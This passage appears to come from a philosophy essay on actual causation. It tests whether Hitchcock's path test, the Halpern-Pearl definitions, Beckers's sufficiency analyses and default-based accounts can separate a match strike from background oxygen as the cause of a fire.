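J. L. Mackie explained the choice of standard by holding that causal claims are relative to a "causal field", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a field of background conditions. We ask what made the difference within the field, so nothing that belongs to the field can be the answer. If the field is rooms with air in them, the match made the difference between the room that burned and the others. The oxygen made the difference if the field is instead chambers in which a machine is striking matches. Choosing a field resembles making a variable exogenous in Halpern and Pearl's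 models, except that Mackie makes the choice part of the causal claim rather than a step in preparing the model.

Jonathan Schaffer's contrasts may also explain why "the oxygen caused the fire" sounds wrong, even though the presence of oxygen rather than a vacuum did cause the fire. In the encyclopedia's example, smoking a pack a day rather than not at all causes Paul's lung cancer, but smoking one pack rather than two does not. Similarly, the air being about 21 percent oxygen rather than 19 did not cause there to be a fire rather than none, because the match would have lit anyway. When nobody has mentioned a vacuum, we may think only of small variations like this one. But we could also choose a small variation for the match, such as striking it with the left hand rather than the right, and then the strike would not count as a cause either. The contrasts single out the match only if we choose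 a drastic alternative to the strike and a mild one to the oxygen.

McDonald takes the relativity furthest, since she builds it into causation itself. In one of her examples, the Prince of Wales has agreed to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15, biscuits are available only during the same period, and the tearoom is twenty minutes' walk away. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt, because he could do only one or the other and would have watered the plant if he hadn't eaten them. If we allow that he might have done both, eating the biscuits was not a cause. McDonald calls a specification of what could have gone differently a modal profile, and concludes that one thing causes another only relative to a modal profile.

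McDonald argues that if we tried to avoid this by allowing every possibility, almost everything would be a direct cause of almost everything later. A car was parked near Seattle one day in 1932. If it had instead passed through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded at the right moment in 2019, it might have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic, and our best physical theories do not rule that out. If we allow this possibility, parking the car was a direct cause of the pandemic. Allowing only the possibilities we take seriously would again make causation depend on us.

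In her own answer, she gives up the idea that there is a single correct causal structure but keeps the idea that causation is independent of our minds. Philosophers often treat these two ideas as one. On her view, we choose which modal profile to attend to, but once we have chosen, what causes what does not depend on us.

Causal relativism allows both verdicts about the fire. If rooms could not have lacked air, there is no alternative to the oxygen's presence, so the oxygen was not a cause, as the fire investigator says. If the room could have been airless, the oxygen was a cause, as the Venusians and the chemist say. But the symmetry between the match and the oxygen returns in the choice of profile, because there is also a profile on which the match had to be struck, and relative to that one the oxygen was a cause and the strike was not. Causal relativism by itself gives us no reason to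 prefer the investigator's profile.

McDonald does suggest a practical reason to name the match as the cause. People seem to prefer causal relations that are portable, meaning that they hold across many everyday situations without our having to track unusual background facts. Striking a match starts a fire wherever there is air and something to burn, and most places where people strike matches have both. Letting oxygen into a room starts a fire only if something there is already hot enough, which is rare. This is a respectable reason, and it rests partly on facts that hold whether or not we care about them. But those facts are about how common air and struck matches are in rooms generally, while the equation F := M AND O describes only one room.

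## Do tests that follow causal paths tell causes from conditions?

Philosophers devised path tests because the but-for test misses causes that have a backup. A standard example, which Ned Hall uses, is a network of five neurons, each of which either fires (1) or does not (0). The equations are:

- D := C
- B := A AND NOT C
- E := B OR D

Suppose A and C both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. C also keeps B from firing. E therefore fires because of C. But if C had not fired, A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire. E fires either way, so it has no but-for dependence on C. Philosophers call this preemption.

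Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gives a version with people. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while his supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot killed the victim, but the victim would have died even if the trainee had not fired.

Lewis's 1973 solution was to treat a chain of but-for dependence as enough for causation, even if the last event does not depend on the first. Here, D would not have fired without C. E would not have fired without D, because C would still have fired and kept B silent. But such chains also exist where nobody sees a cause. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming and ducks. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, yet it sounds wrong to say that the boulder's fall caused him to survive.

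### Hitchcock's test

Hitchcock's alternative is to examine one path at a time. A path, which he calls a route, runs from one variable to another along arrows that all point the same way. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a path from the candidate cause to the effect.
2. Find every variable that lies between the candidate and the effect on some other path but not on the chosen one, and hold it at its actual value.
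3. Change the candidate and see whether the effect changes.

If the effect changes, the path is active. The candidate is a cause if at least one path from it to the effect is active. The table shows what happens to the neurons.

| | C | A | D | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C does not fire | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C does not fire, and we hold B at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
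| A does not fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two paths lead from C to E, one through D and one through B. To test the path through D, we hold B at 0, its actual value, and switch C off. E then changes from 1 to 0, as the third row shows, so C is a cause. A has only one path to E, through B, so we hold nothing fixed. Switching A off leaves E at 1, so A fails the test.

With the assassins, the test is to ask what would have happened if neither the trainee nor the supervisor had shot. Hitchcock thinks people find the case so easy because this is a natural question. We also don't need to know beforehand that the trainee's shot caused the supervisor to hold fire, because the equations already show which variables lie on the other path.

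A candidate cause can fail the test even when each step of its path represents real influence. In another of Hitchcock's cases, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the explosion depends on whether he presses the detonator with either hand. But without the bite he would have pressed it with his right hand, so the explosion does not depend on the bite.

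### The fire

In the fire model, one arrow leads from M to F and another from O to F. Each path is a single step, so there are no other variables to hold fixed, and Hitchcock's test reduces to the but-for test. The strike and the oxygen both pass that test.

There is only one path from O to F, so choosing a different one can't help. The arrow is legitimate because it represents influence, and an effect that needs an enabler must be open to that enabler's influence. The path passes the test if this influence makes a difference in the actual circumstances, which it does because someone has struck a match.

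Oxygen would fail the test if we held M at 0, because without a strike the fire does not start whether or not there is oxygen. But the test does not allow this change, because M is actually 1 and does not lie on a path from O to F. Holding O at 0 would make the strike fail the test in the same way.

James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) distinguishes several relations that a path can represent, but these do not separate the match from the oxygen either. The review *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* lists direct, total and actual causes among them. McDonald explains that a direct cause of a variable has an arrow to it, while a total cause can change it in some context with nothing held fixed. Both M and O are direct and total causes of F.

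### Adding intermediate steps

One might reply that the fire model is too crude. Striking a match produces friction, friction produces heat, and the heat ignites the match, while the oxygen is merely there. We can add variables for friction (R), heat (H) and ignition (I):

- R := M
- H := R
- I := H AND O
- F := I

The strike now has a path of four arrows to the fire, M → R → H → I → F. But the match needs oxygen to ignite, so the oxygen joins the same chain at I, giving the path O → I → F. If we set O to 0, the match still gets hot but does not ignite, and F is 0. The strike and the oxygen again each have only one path to the fire, and both pass the test.

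The result is the same if the oxygen joins the chain later. Suppose the match has already ignited and the curtains need oxygen to catch fire. The last equation becomes F := I AND O, and O now has a second path, directly to F. To test that path, we hold I at 1 and set O to 0, and F is again 0. The modeller can choose where the oxygen enters, but an accurate model that includes O must have some path from O to F, since otherwise removing the oxygen could not prevent the fire.

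The strike's longer path doesn't show that the strike is the cause, because we could lengthen the oxygen's path by adding variables for air drifting towards the match and for oxygen molecules meeting hot vapour. Hitchcock notes that whether a path is direct depends on which variables the model contains. If we counted only direct causes in the model with a direct arrow from O to F, we would include the oxygen and leave out the strike.

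Adding variables does sometimes settle which of two candidates is a cause. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) discusses the case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a target, here a window, and Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's. A model with variables only for the two throws and the window uses OR, which is symmetric between the throws, so a test must count both throws as causes or neither. The solution is to add variables for whether each rock hits the window, with an equation that prevents Billy's rock from hitting it if Suzy's does. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the window and remove Suzy's throw, the window survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw leaves the window broken, so his is not.

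These variables help because they represent a real difference between the two throws. Suzy's rock hit the window, and Billy's flew through the gap where the window had been. Unlike Billy's rock, the oxygen reached the match and took part in the burning, so a more detailed model will show its path running all the way to the fire. Nothing interrupts an enabler like oxygen, so it lacks the feature that makes preempted backups fail Hitchcock's test.

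One arrangement of extra variables does separate the match from the oxygen under Hitchcock's test, but the reason has nothing to do with enabling. Suppose that all the room's oxygen comes from outside through two vents, either of which would let in enough. O now stands for whether there is oxygen outside, and the fire still depends on O. But when we test the path through one vent, we have to hold the other at its actual value, so it keeps supplying oxygen even after we set O to 0, and the fire still starts. The same happens when we test the other path, so neither path is active and O fails the test, while the strike passes.

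We can exclude the strike just as easily. Suppose that it throws off two sparks, either of which would start a fire with oxygen present, and that the model again has a single variable for oxygen in the room. When we test the path through one spark, we hold the other spark in place. The strike now fails the test and the oxygen passes. The result depends on how many vents or sparks the modeller has included, and no one would call the oxygen a background condition just because it came in through two vents.

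These examples also show that but-for dependence does not guarantee an active path, contrary to what Andreas and Günther say in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*. Hitchcock mentions in a footnote that we sometimes judge causation by a factor's net effect along all its paths. By that standard, both the strike and the oxygen would be causes in both examples, since the fire would not have started if either had been missing.

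### Leaving out remote possibilities

Whether the boulder's fall counts as a cause of the hiker's survival also depends on the choice of variables. In a model with variables only for the fall, the hiker's ducking and his survival, no path from the fall to his survival is active. The fall is therefore not a cause, which is what most people think. The result changes if we add a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, at a moment when it is too late to duck. If we hold the boulder there but suppose that it never fell, the hiker has no warning, does not duck, and dies. The path through his ducking is now active, so the fall counts as a cause of his survival.

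Hitchcock replies that the larger model is inappropriate because nobody takes seriously the possibility that a boulder appears in front of someone's head without having fallen. In his view, a model must entail no false counterfactuals and must not treat overlapping events as if one caused the other. It should also leave out possibilities that we consider too remote, a requirement he describes as pragmatic. Andreas and Günther doubt that this requirement gives the right results. Hitchcock's solution to the rock-throwing case relies on the possibility that Billy's rock still misses the window when Suzy does not throw, which seems as impossible as the boulder's sudden appearance.

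A modeller could use the same requirement to drop the oxygen variable, O, from the fire model, but that decision would come before any test and would not depend on the causal paths.

Gallow's rules for tracing a process along a path depend on which values are defaults, and the equations do not specify this.

### When two causes are each enough

Hitchcock's test also misses some causes, as in cases of symmetric overdetermination. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the window at the same instant, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each throw has a direct path to the window, with nothing to hold fixed, and if either throw is removed, the other still breaks the window. Neither path is active, so the test counts neither throw as a cause.

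Lewis thought that people have no firm intuitions about such cases, so a theory that handles other cases well could settle them. Woodward disagreed, and Andreas and Günther side with him, since it would be odd to say that neither throw broke the window.

Hitchcock therefore offers a weaker test. It lets us change the values of variables off the path, provided that, with the candidate cause held at its actual value, the change doesn't alter any later variable on the path, including the effect. To test Suzy's throw, we suppose that Billy did not throw. The window still breaks, so this change is allowed. If we then remove Suzy's throw as well, the window does not break, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, Billy's throw is also a cause.

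Andreas and Günther report that Woodward's definition of actual causation corresponds to this weaker test, and McDonald also groups the two together. The important difference is therefore between Hitchcock's original test, which uses only actual values, and the weaker version that he and Woodward share. Hitchcock admits that the weaker version is less intuitive and less well motivated.

The weaker test still handles the neurons correctly. E would depend on A only if we stopped both C and D from firing. But if A fired and C did not, B would fire, which it did not actually do. Because B is on the path from A to E, this change is not allowed under the rule, so A still fails the test.

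The weaker test does not help us classify the oxygen as a condition rather than a cause. Anything that passes Hitchcock's original test also passes the weaker one, because we can still hold variables at their actual values. The weaker test also lets us hold nothing fixed, so but-for dependence is always enough to pass. This removes the odd results with the vents and the sparks, but it also makes the oxygen a cause in every accurate model that has a variable for it. Halpern and Pearl's definitions replace the single path with a division of the variables into two sets, which gives a modeller more freedom over what to hold fixed.

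## Do tests based on interventions do better?

Halpern and Pearl published their definition of actual causation in 2001 and later updated it in *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. In all three versions, we look for an intervention on the candidate cause that would remove the effect, and we don't have to pick a path. We may intervene on other variables at the same time.

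### The modified definition

The 2015 version is the easiest to state. The candidate cause can be the value of one variable or the values of several variables together. It is an actual cause of an effect, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: The candidate and the effect both occurred.
- AC2: Some change to the candidate removes the effect while we freeze a set of other variables at their actual values. The set can be empty.
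- AC3: No smaller part of the candidate meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, let X be the candidate's variables and W the ones we freeze. Let x′ be the changed values of X, and w the actual values of W. AC2 requires that, for some choice of W and x′,

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E

which means "if we set X to x′ and held W at w, the effect E would not occur".

When Suzy's rock breaks the window just before Billy's arrives, AC2 lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the window, as Hitchcock's path test does. But once we have picked a path, Hitchcock's test determines which variables we hold fixed, whereas AC2 lets us hold fixed any other variables we like, or none. Oxygen that enters a room through two vents therefore passes AC2, because we can remove the oxygen without holding either vent fixed.

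AC3 keeps irrelevant facts out of causes. Without it, striking a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire, since changing both would prevent the fire.

In the fire model, the three conditions work out as follows:

- The strike, M = 1: The strike and the fire both occurred. The fire has but-for dependence on the strike, so AC2 holds with nothing frozen. A single variable has no smaller part, so the strike is a cause.
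- The oxygen, O = 1: The oxygen meets all three conditions in the same way, so it is also a cause.
- The strike and the oxygen together: Both occurred, and setting both to 0 removes the fire. But the strike meets AC1 and AC2 by itself, so the pair fails AC3.

Under this definition, each of the two conditions is therefore a separate cause, but the two together are not a cause. Mill, by contrast, thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions.

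### The two earlier versions

The original and updated versions let us set other variables to values they did not actually have. We divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate, the effect and the variables that carry influence from one to the other. W contains the rest, which we may set to any values. As in AC2, changing the candidate must then remove the effect.

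This freedom would make too many things count as causes, so Halpern and Pearl add a check. If the candidate cause keeps its actual value, the effect must still occur under the new values of W, even if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values. The updated version also requires the effect to occur when we change only some of the variables in W and leave the rest alone.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, quotes an example that Halpern and Pearl used to justify the stricter check. A prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man shoots with his own gun. Let G stand for loading the gun, D for the second man's shooting and T for the third man's. The equation for the prisoner's death is

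P := (G AND D) OR T

In fact the first man loads the gun, the second never fires it, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the original version, we can set D to 1 and T to 0. The death then depends on G, so loading a gun that nobody fired counts as a cause. Under the updated version, we must also try setting T to 0 while leaving D at 0. The prisoner then lives even though the gun is loaded, so loading it doesn't count as a cause.

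Halpern's modified version handles the gun more simply, by letting us freeze variables only at their actual values. The second man did not shoot, so we may not suppose that he did. Halpern adopts this restriction because we defend our judgement about Suzy and Billy by pointing to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit and his did not. The restriction also makes the extra check unnecessary, because freezing variables at their actual values can never change the effect while the candidate cause keeps its own actual value.

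These differences don't matter for the match and the oxygen, because we can leave W empty, and all three versions then give the same result. *Causes and Explanations* also defines a stricter relation called strong causation, which requires the candidate to bring about the effect whatever values the variables in W take. This requirement also makes no difference when W is empty.

### Lightning or a match

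The versions do disagree about a fire with two sufficient causes. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have burned the forest down. If L stands for the lightning and M for the match, the equation is

F := L OR M

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls this the disjunctive model, and the version with AND the conjunctive model. In the disjunctive model, neither factor is a but-for cause of the fire. The original and updated versions let us suppose that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match.

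The modified version doesn't allow that supposition, because someone did drop the match. If we remove only the lightning, the forest still burns, and holding the match variable at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. The same is true if we remove only the match, so neither factor passes the test alone. Removing both prevents the fire, and no smaller change would, so the pair is the cause under this version.

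Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause", and he thinks these parts are often what people ordinarily call causes. Beckers reports that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" and "cause" as synonyms. On this looser reading, all three versions count the lightning and the match as causes. Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the two older ones. The converse fails when, for example, a major and a sergeant both order a charge and the soldiers follow the higher rank. The older versions count the sergeant's order as a cause of the charge, but the modified version does not count it even as part of one.

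The difference between a cause and part of a cause might seem useful for background conditions. We can test this by adding oxygen to the forest:

F := (L OR M) AND O

| What the fire needs | Causes under the original and updated versions | Causes under the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Strike and oxygen | strike; oxygen | strike; oxygen |
| Lightning or match | lightning; match | the pair of lightning and match |
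| Lightning or match, and oxygen | lightning; match; oxygen | oxygen; the pair of lightning and match |

If we read the modified version strictly, the oxygen caused the forest fire and the arsonist's match did not, which is the reverse of what people would say. This is because the match and the lightning can substitute for each other, but nothing can substitute for the oxygen. If we instead count parts of causes as causes, the modified version again treats all three factors alike.

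Even the looser reading leaves out some factors, but they are not background conditions. Beckers discusses an objection from Rosenberg and Glymour about a gang whose leader orders his obedient followers to join him in shooting someone. Any one of the shots would have been fatal. The death depends on the leader's act by itself, because without it nobody would have shot. A candidate cause that adds a follower's shot to the leader's act therefore fails AC3, so the followers' shots are not even parts of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable".

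### Why a needed condition always passes

Halpern proved that if the value of a single variable is a but-for cause of an effect, it is a cause under all three versions of the definition. The proof leaves W empty, which reduces AC2 to the but-for test. The older versions also require that the effect still occur when we keep the candidate at its actual value and reset other variables to theirs. It does, because this changes nothing. AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part.

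An effect would not have occurred without its background conditions. If an accurate model has an endogenous variable for such a condition, and one value of the variable represents the condition's absence, then setting the variable to that value removes the effect. The condition is therefore a but-for cause, and so a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The same is true of the dryness of the match and the fuel in the room. Halpern and Pearl designed AC2 to admit causes that the but-for test misses, and AC3 only removes unnecessary factors from candidate causes that combine several. Neither condition can exclude a single factor that passes the but-for test.

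A backup doesn't reliably keep an enabler from counting as a cause either. Suppose the fire needs a strike and at least one open vent, and both vents are open. Neither vent is a but-for cause, yet closing both would have prevented the fire. Under the modified version, the two open vents together are a cause, just as the lightning and the match are.

A modeller can still keep the oxygen off the list of causes by making it exogenous. Beckers proposes a convention that rules this out, though for a different reason. Suppose a model contains the equation Y := X OR U, where U is exogenous and both X and U equal 1. X can't count as a cause under the Halpern and Pearl definitions, because they hold U fixed at 1. Beckers therefore uses exogenous variables only to supply the values of endogenous ones. If an exogenous variable has any other role, an endogenous copy replaces it in the equations. The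 fire model already has this form, with O := U<sub>O</sub>. Under this convention, a modeller who doesn't want the oxygen to be a cause has to leave it out of the equations.

Adding variables to the model won't remove the oxygen from the list of causes either, provided the additions preserve all the relations between the variables already in it. But-for dependence is one of those relations, so the oxygen remains a cause in every such extension. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that, even under this restriction, a factor without but-for dependence can switch between being a cause and not being one infinitely often as a modeller adds variables.

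### Tests that start from sufficiency

The tests so far are based on what would have happened without the candidate. Lawyers have another test, which counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the effect. Hart and Honoré first described it, Richard Wright worked it out in detail, and J. L. Mackie put forward a closely related idea.

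The NESS test counts both the lightning and the match as causes. The lightning is enough by itself, so it is a necessary element of a sufficient set with one member, and the same goes for the match. In the room, the match and the oxygen are enough only together, so each is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and the test counts both as causes again. Hart and Honoré needed further criteria, abnormality and voluntary action, to distinguish the match from the oxygen.

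Halpern objects that the NESS test lacks a clear definition of when a set of events is sufficient. He offers one based on structural equations, and the resulting test agrees with the Halpern and Pearl definition on every example in *Causes and Explanations*. One of those examples is a fire that needs two arsonists' matches, which has the same equation as the fire that needs a match and oxygen.

Beckers examines the idea more systematically, starting with three kinds of sufficiency:

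- A set of facts is directly sufficient if it guarantees the effect whatever values all the other variables take.
- It is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the effect through a chain of directly sufficient steps.
- It is weakly sufficient if it guarantees the effect when the other variables simply follow their equations.

Each guarantee can apply in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six notions of sufficiency. "Necessary" also has two readings. On the contrastive reading, the set would no longer be sufficient if the candidate had some other value. On the minimal reading, the rest of the set is not sufficient by itself. Combining the six notions with the two readings gives twelve definitions of actual causation.

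To apply direct sufficiency to the oxygen, we take the set that contains the strike and the oxygen, which guarantees the fire. If we replace the oxygen with a vacuum, the set guarantees no fire, so the oxygen is necessary in the contrastive sense. If we delete the oxygen and say nothing about the air, the strike alone guarantees nothing, so the oxygen is also necessary in the minimal sense. The strike passes both tests in the same way. In this model, eleven of the twelve definitions count both factors as causes. The twelfth combines the minimal reading with weak sufficiency in the actual context. Nothing can satisfy it, because in the actual context the effect follows anyway if we leave the other variables alone.

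Beckers proved that one of the eleven, the contrastive reading combined with weak sufficiency in the actual context, is equivalent to Halpern's modified version. The modified version is therefore a form of the NESS test, even though it has no explicit sufficiency condition. The original and updated versions match none of the twelve.

### A sufficiency test that can separate them

One of Beckers's twelve definitions does separate the match from the oxygen if we change the model slightly. This definition combines the minimal reading with weak sufficiency in every context. The change is to replace O := U<sub>O</sub> with O := 1, so that the room has oxygen in every context unless someone intervenes. The strike is then sufficient for the fire by itself, so it meets the definition. The oxygen doesn't, because it isn't sufficient without the strike and isn't necessary once the strike is in the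 set.

This is close to how people talk about causes. It also gives the right answer for the factory that strikes matches all day in an airless chamber, where we would write M := 1 and O := U<sub>O</sub>, and only the oxygen would pass the test. But the modeller has drawn the distinction by deciding which factor is present in every context, and the equation for the fire is the same in both cases.

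Beckers rejects this definition because it violates the principle that but-for dependence is enough for causation. He calls this principle Dependence and reports that it is widely accepted. In the altered model, for example, the fire still depends on the oxygen, so by Dependence the oxygen is a cause. The definition also wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause of the broken window, because the window breaks in every context in which he throws, even when Suzy's rock gets there first.

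Beckers also rejects the definitions based on direct sufficiency, which violate Dependence in a different way. Under these definitions, only variables with an arrow directly to the effect count as causes, so the strike does not count as one in the model with the curtains.

Beckers prefers a definition that combines the contrastive reading with strong sufficiency. It satisfies Dependence, so it counts the oxygen as a cause. The prisoner's death shows how it treats other enabling acts, such as loading a gun for someone else. Under Beckers's definition, the loading is a cause of the death exactly when the second man shoots. The updated and modified versions are less consistent. If the second man shoots only because the third does, they no longer count the loading as a cause, even though the second man fired the loaded gun. Beckers takes this as a reason to prefer his own definition. On either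 view, an enabler is a cause in some cases and not in others, but it is never ruled out simply because it is an enabler.

### Recent reformulations

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restates the modified definition so that it applies to any theory of counterfactuals. Leaving aside minimality, A is a cause of B if both are true and, for some true statement C, B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. When A is the presence of oxygen, C can be the statement that someone struck the match. Halpern and Pass prove that, with a suitable choice of the statements allowed as C, the new definition agrees with the modified one in every causal model without loops.

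The results can differ outside such models. In one of their examples, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. The modified definition counts his running away as a cause, because entering the right code would have prevented the explosion. If we allow only simple statements as C, the new definition makes the answer depend on what Bob would have entered had he stayed, so his running away is a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't.

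The new definition also permits backtracking, in which we suppose that earlier events were different too. If Suzy doesn't throw her rock either in the nearest situation where Billy doesn't throw his, then Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken window. But backtracking doesn't stop oxygen from counting as a cause of the fire. As long as the equation for the fire still holds, there is no fire in any situation without oxygen, whether or not anyone strikes a match, so it doesn't matter which of those situations is nearest.

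Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) do without interventions in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*. They describe a situation by its facts and causal rules, and compare situations by which facts and rules they share. They prove that Halpern's modified definition has an exact equivalent in these terms. Whether the oxygen counts as a cause therefore doesn't depend on defining causation by interventions.

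Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, keep the modified definition and give an algorithm that lists every cause it yields. Earlier exact methods found only a single smallest cause, which isn't enough to divide responsibility among all the causes. The new algorithm works backwards from the absence of the effect. For an AND equation, it starts with the three rows of the table with no fire and looks for changes to the actual situation that lead to one of them. Woydt and colleagues prove that it misses no causes and includes no false ones. In their tests on random models, it handled up to 15 variables but ran out of memory at 16.

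Their worked example is a forest fire with lightning and an arsonist. If either is enough to start the fire, the algorithm returns the pair, but if the fire needs both, it returns each one separately and discards the pair. The second model is isomorphic to the fire in the room, meaning that the two are identical once we rename the variables. The complete list of causes for the fire in the room therefore includes both the strike and the oxygen. If we added variables for the fuel and the dryness of the match, the list would grow to four, and nothing in it would distinguish the strike from the other three.

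## Can defaults or normality supply the missing distinction?

The strike and the oxygen are interchangeable within one model. Gallow describes a related problem that arises between models, because two stories can have isomorphic models even though people see causation in only one of them. Here are three of Gallow's stories:

- Britain and the United States each send an agent to assassinate a president. The British agent gives poison to the president's chef. The American agent sees this and abandons a plan to set off explosives in the palace. The chef poisons the food and the president dies.
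- A tornado approaches a farm and Aunt Em runs to the storm cellar. The tornado destroys the house, but she survives.
- A lamp's power cord splits into a left wire and a right wire, and a switch directs any current along one or the other. Filipa moves the switch from right to left in the morning. In the evening Phoebe turns on the power and the lamp lights.

With some letters changed, the equations are:

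| | President | Tornado | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A = 1 (British agent supplies poison) | T = 1 (tornado comes) | W = 1 (switch points left) |
| First path | P := A (food contains poison) | C := T (Aunt Em is in the cellar) | L := W (current in left wire) |
| Second path | E := NOT A (explosives go off) | H := NOT T (house is standing) | R := NOT W (current in right wire) |
| Outcome | D := P OR E (president dies) | S := C OR H (Aunt Em survives) | B := L OR R (lamp is on) |

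The British agent caused the president's death by delivering the poison. But few people would say that the tornado caused Aunt Em to survive, since she survived in spite of it. Pointing the switch to the left also doesn't seem to have caused the lamp to light. Filipa only determined which wire carried the current, so the credit for the light belongs to Phoebe alone.

In every column the actual values are 1, 1, 0 and 1 from top to bottom, and the equations differ only in their letters. A test that uses only equations and actual values must therefore treat the three stories alike. The but-for test finds no cause in any of them. For example, the explosives would have killed the president if the poison had not. Hitchcock's path test finds a cause in all three. For the tornado, it holds H at 0 and sets T to 0, which means supposing that the house collapses on a calm day with Aunt Em inside. She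 would then die, so the tornado counts as a cause of her survival.

### Default and deviant values

Hall (2007), in *Structural equations and causation*, argued that the standard approaches fail because they leave out the difference between a system's default states and deviations from them. A default value stands for the state that holds if nothing happens, and a deviant value for a departure from it. According to Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, a default state typically sustains itself, so we expect a system to stay in it unless something intervenes. Temporary events usually count as deviant, as do actions that require someone to move.

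Gallow suggests another way to recognise defaults, based on what we imagine when we suppose that something isn't the case. If the chef had not poisoned the food, we assume he would have cooked an ordinary meal, not shot the president. The ordinary meal is therefore more default than the poisoned one. But if we suppose that Ali isn't just standing about, no particular alternative comes to mind, which suggests that standing about was the default.

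A match stays unstruck until someone strikes it, and the air in a room stays there unless someone removes it, so in the fire model the default value of M is 0 and the default value of O is 1. Only the strike departs from its default. This distinguishes it from the oxygen, but the distinction comes from our knowledge of matches and rooms rather than from the equation F := M AND O.

### Tracing a process

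Gallow uses defaults in a procedure for tracing the effects of a cause. We change the candidate cause from its actual value to some alternative, and then work through the later variables in order:

1. At each variable, we apply the changes we have already recorded to its equation and leave the other inputs at their actual values. If the variable's value changes, we can record that change too.
2. If the new value is more default than the actual one, we must record the change.
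3. Otherwise we may ignore the change. But once we record a change of this optional kind, we must record every later change that the first step allows, until they all lead into a single variable.

The candidate is a cause if the recorded changes reach the effect, provided that we did not start from more variables than we needed.

In the president example, we set A to 0. The food is then free of poison, and we must set P to 0 because poisoning the food was a departure from the default. The explosives would now go off, but we may keep E at 0 because leaving them unused was the default. With P and E both at 0, the president lives, so the British agent's act was a cause of the president's death.

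In the tornado case, we set T to 0, so Aunt Em is not in the cellar and the house is standing. This time we must record both changes, because the destruction of the house was a departure from the default. She still survives with C at 0 and H at 1, so the process never reaches her survival. In the lamp case, neither position of the switch is more of a default than the other. We therefore start with an optional change and must record what happens in both wires, and the lamp lights either way.

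Most people would give these verdicts. But the procedure counts both factors in the fire as causes. Gallow shows that recording every change, optional or not, is equivalent to applying the but-for test. So anything that passes that test still counts as a cause, however normal it is.

In Gallow's terms, the strike leads to the fire by a productive process, which contains all the departures from defaults and nothing else. Because the oxygen's presence was a default, it leads to the fire only by a dependence process, which contains every change.

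We could therefore exclude the oxygen by requiring a productive process, but that would also exclude other causes. In another of Gallow's examples, Dalton disables a museum's alarm and James steals the jewels. Dalton's sabotage leads to the theft only through the alarm's silence, which is a default, so under this requirement the sabotage would not be a cause of the theft.

### Dependence that needs another cause

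Hitchcock also uses defaults to mark the difference, but he does not deny that enablers are causes. He starts from a principle, adapted from Leibniz, that if every input to an equation takes its default value, the output should too, so a deviant outcome needs a deviant input to explain it.

Hitchcock then considers the network formed by the candidate cause, the effect and all the variables on paths between them. The network is self-contained if each variable after the first takes a default value whenever its inputs from within the network take default values and its other inputs keep their actual values. He proposes that in a self-contained network, the candidate causes the effect if and only if the effect has a but-for dependence on it.

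The network from the match strike (M) to the fire (F) is self-contained. If M has its default value of 0 and oxygen is present, F also has its default value, and there is no fire. The fire depends on the strike, so the strike is a cause. But the network from the oxygen (O) to F is not self-contained, because when O has its default value of 1, someone has still struck the match, and F takes the deviant value 1. To explain the fire, we have to look outside this network to the strike.

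Hitchcock calls dependence in a network of the second kind parasitic. In one of his examples, an assassin poisons a man's coffee, and the man's digestion carries the poison into his blood. The man's death depends on his digestion, but only because the assassin poisoned the coffee. Hitchcock takes no position on whether parasitic dependence is causation.

His category also includes more than background conditions. Suppose a bodyguard gives the victim an antidote and the victim survives. His survival depends on the antidote only because somebody poisoned him, so this dependence is also parasitic. Yet we would credit the bodyguard with saving him, and we wouldn't consider the antidote a background condition.

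### Ranking situations by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock go further and use normality to exclude some factors from the causes. They extend the model with a normality ordering, which ranks situations from more to less normal. A situation here is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, whether or not those values satisfy the equations. Two situations may be incomparable, for example when each contains an oddity that the other lacks.

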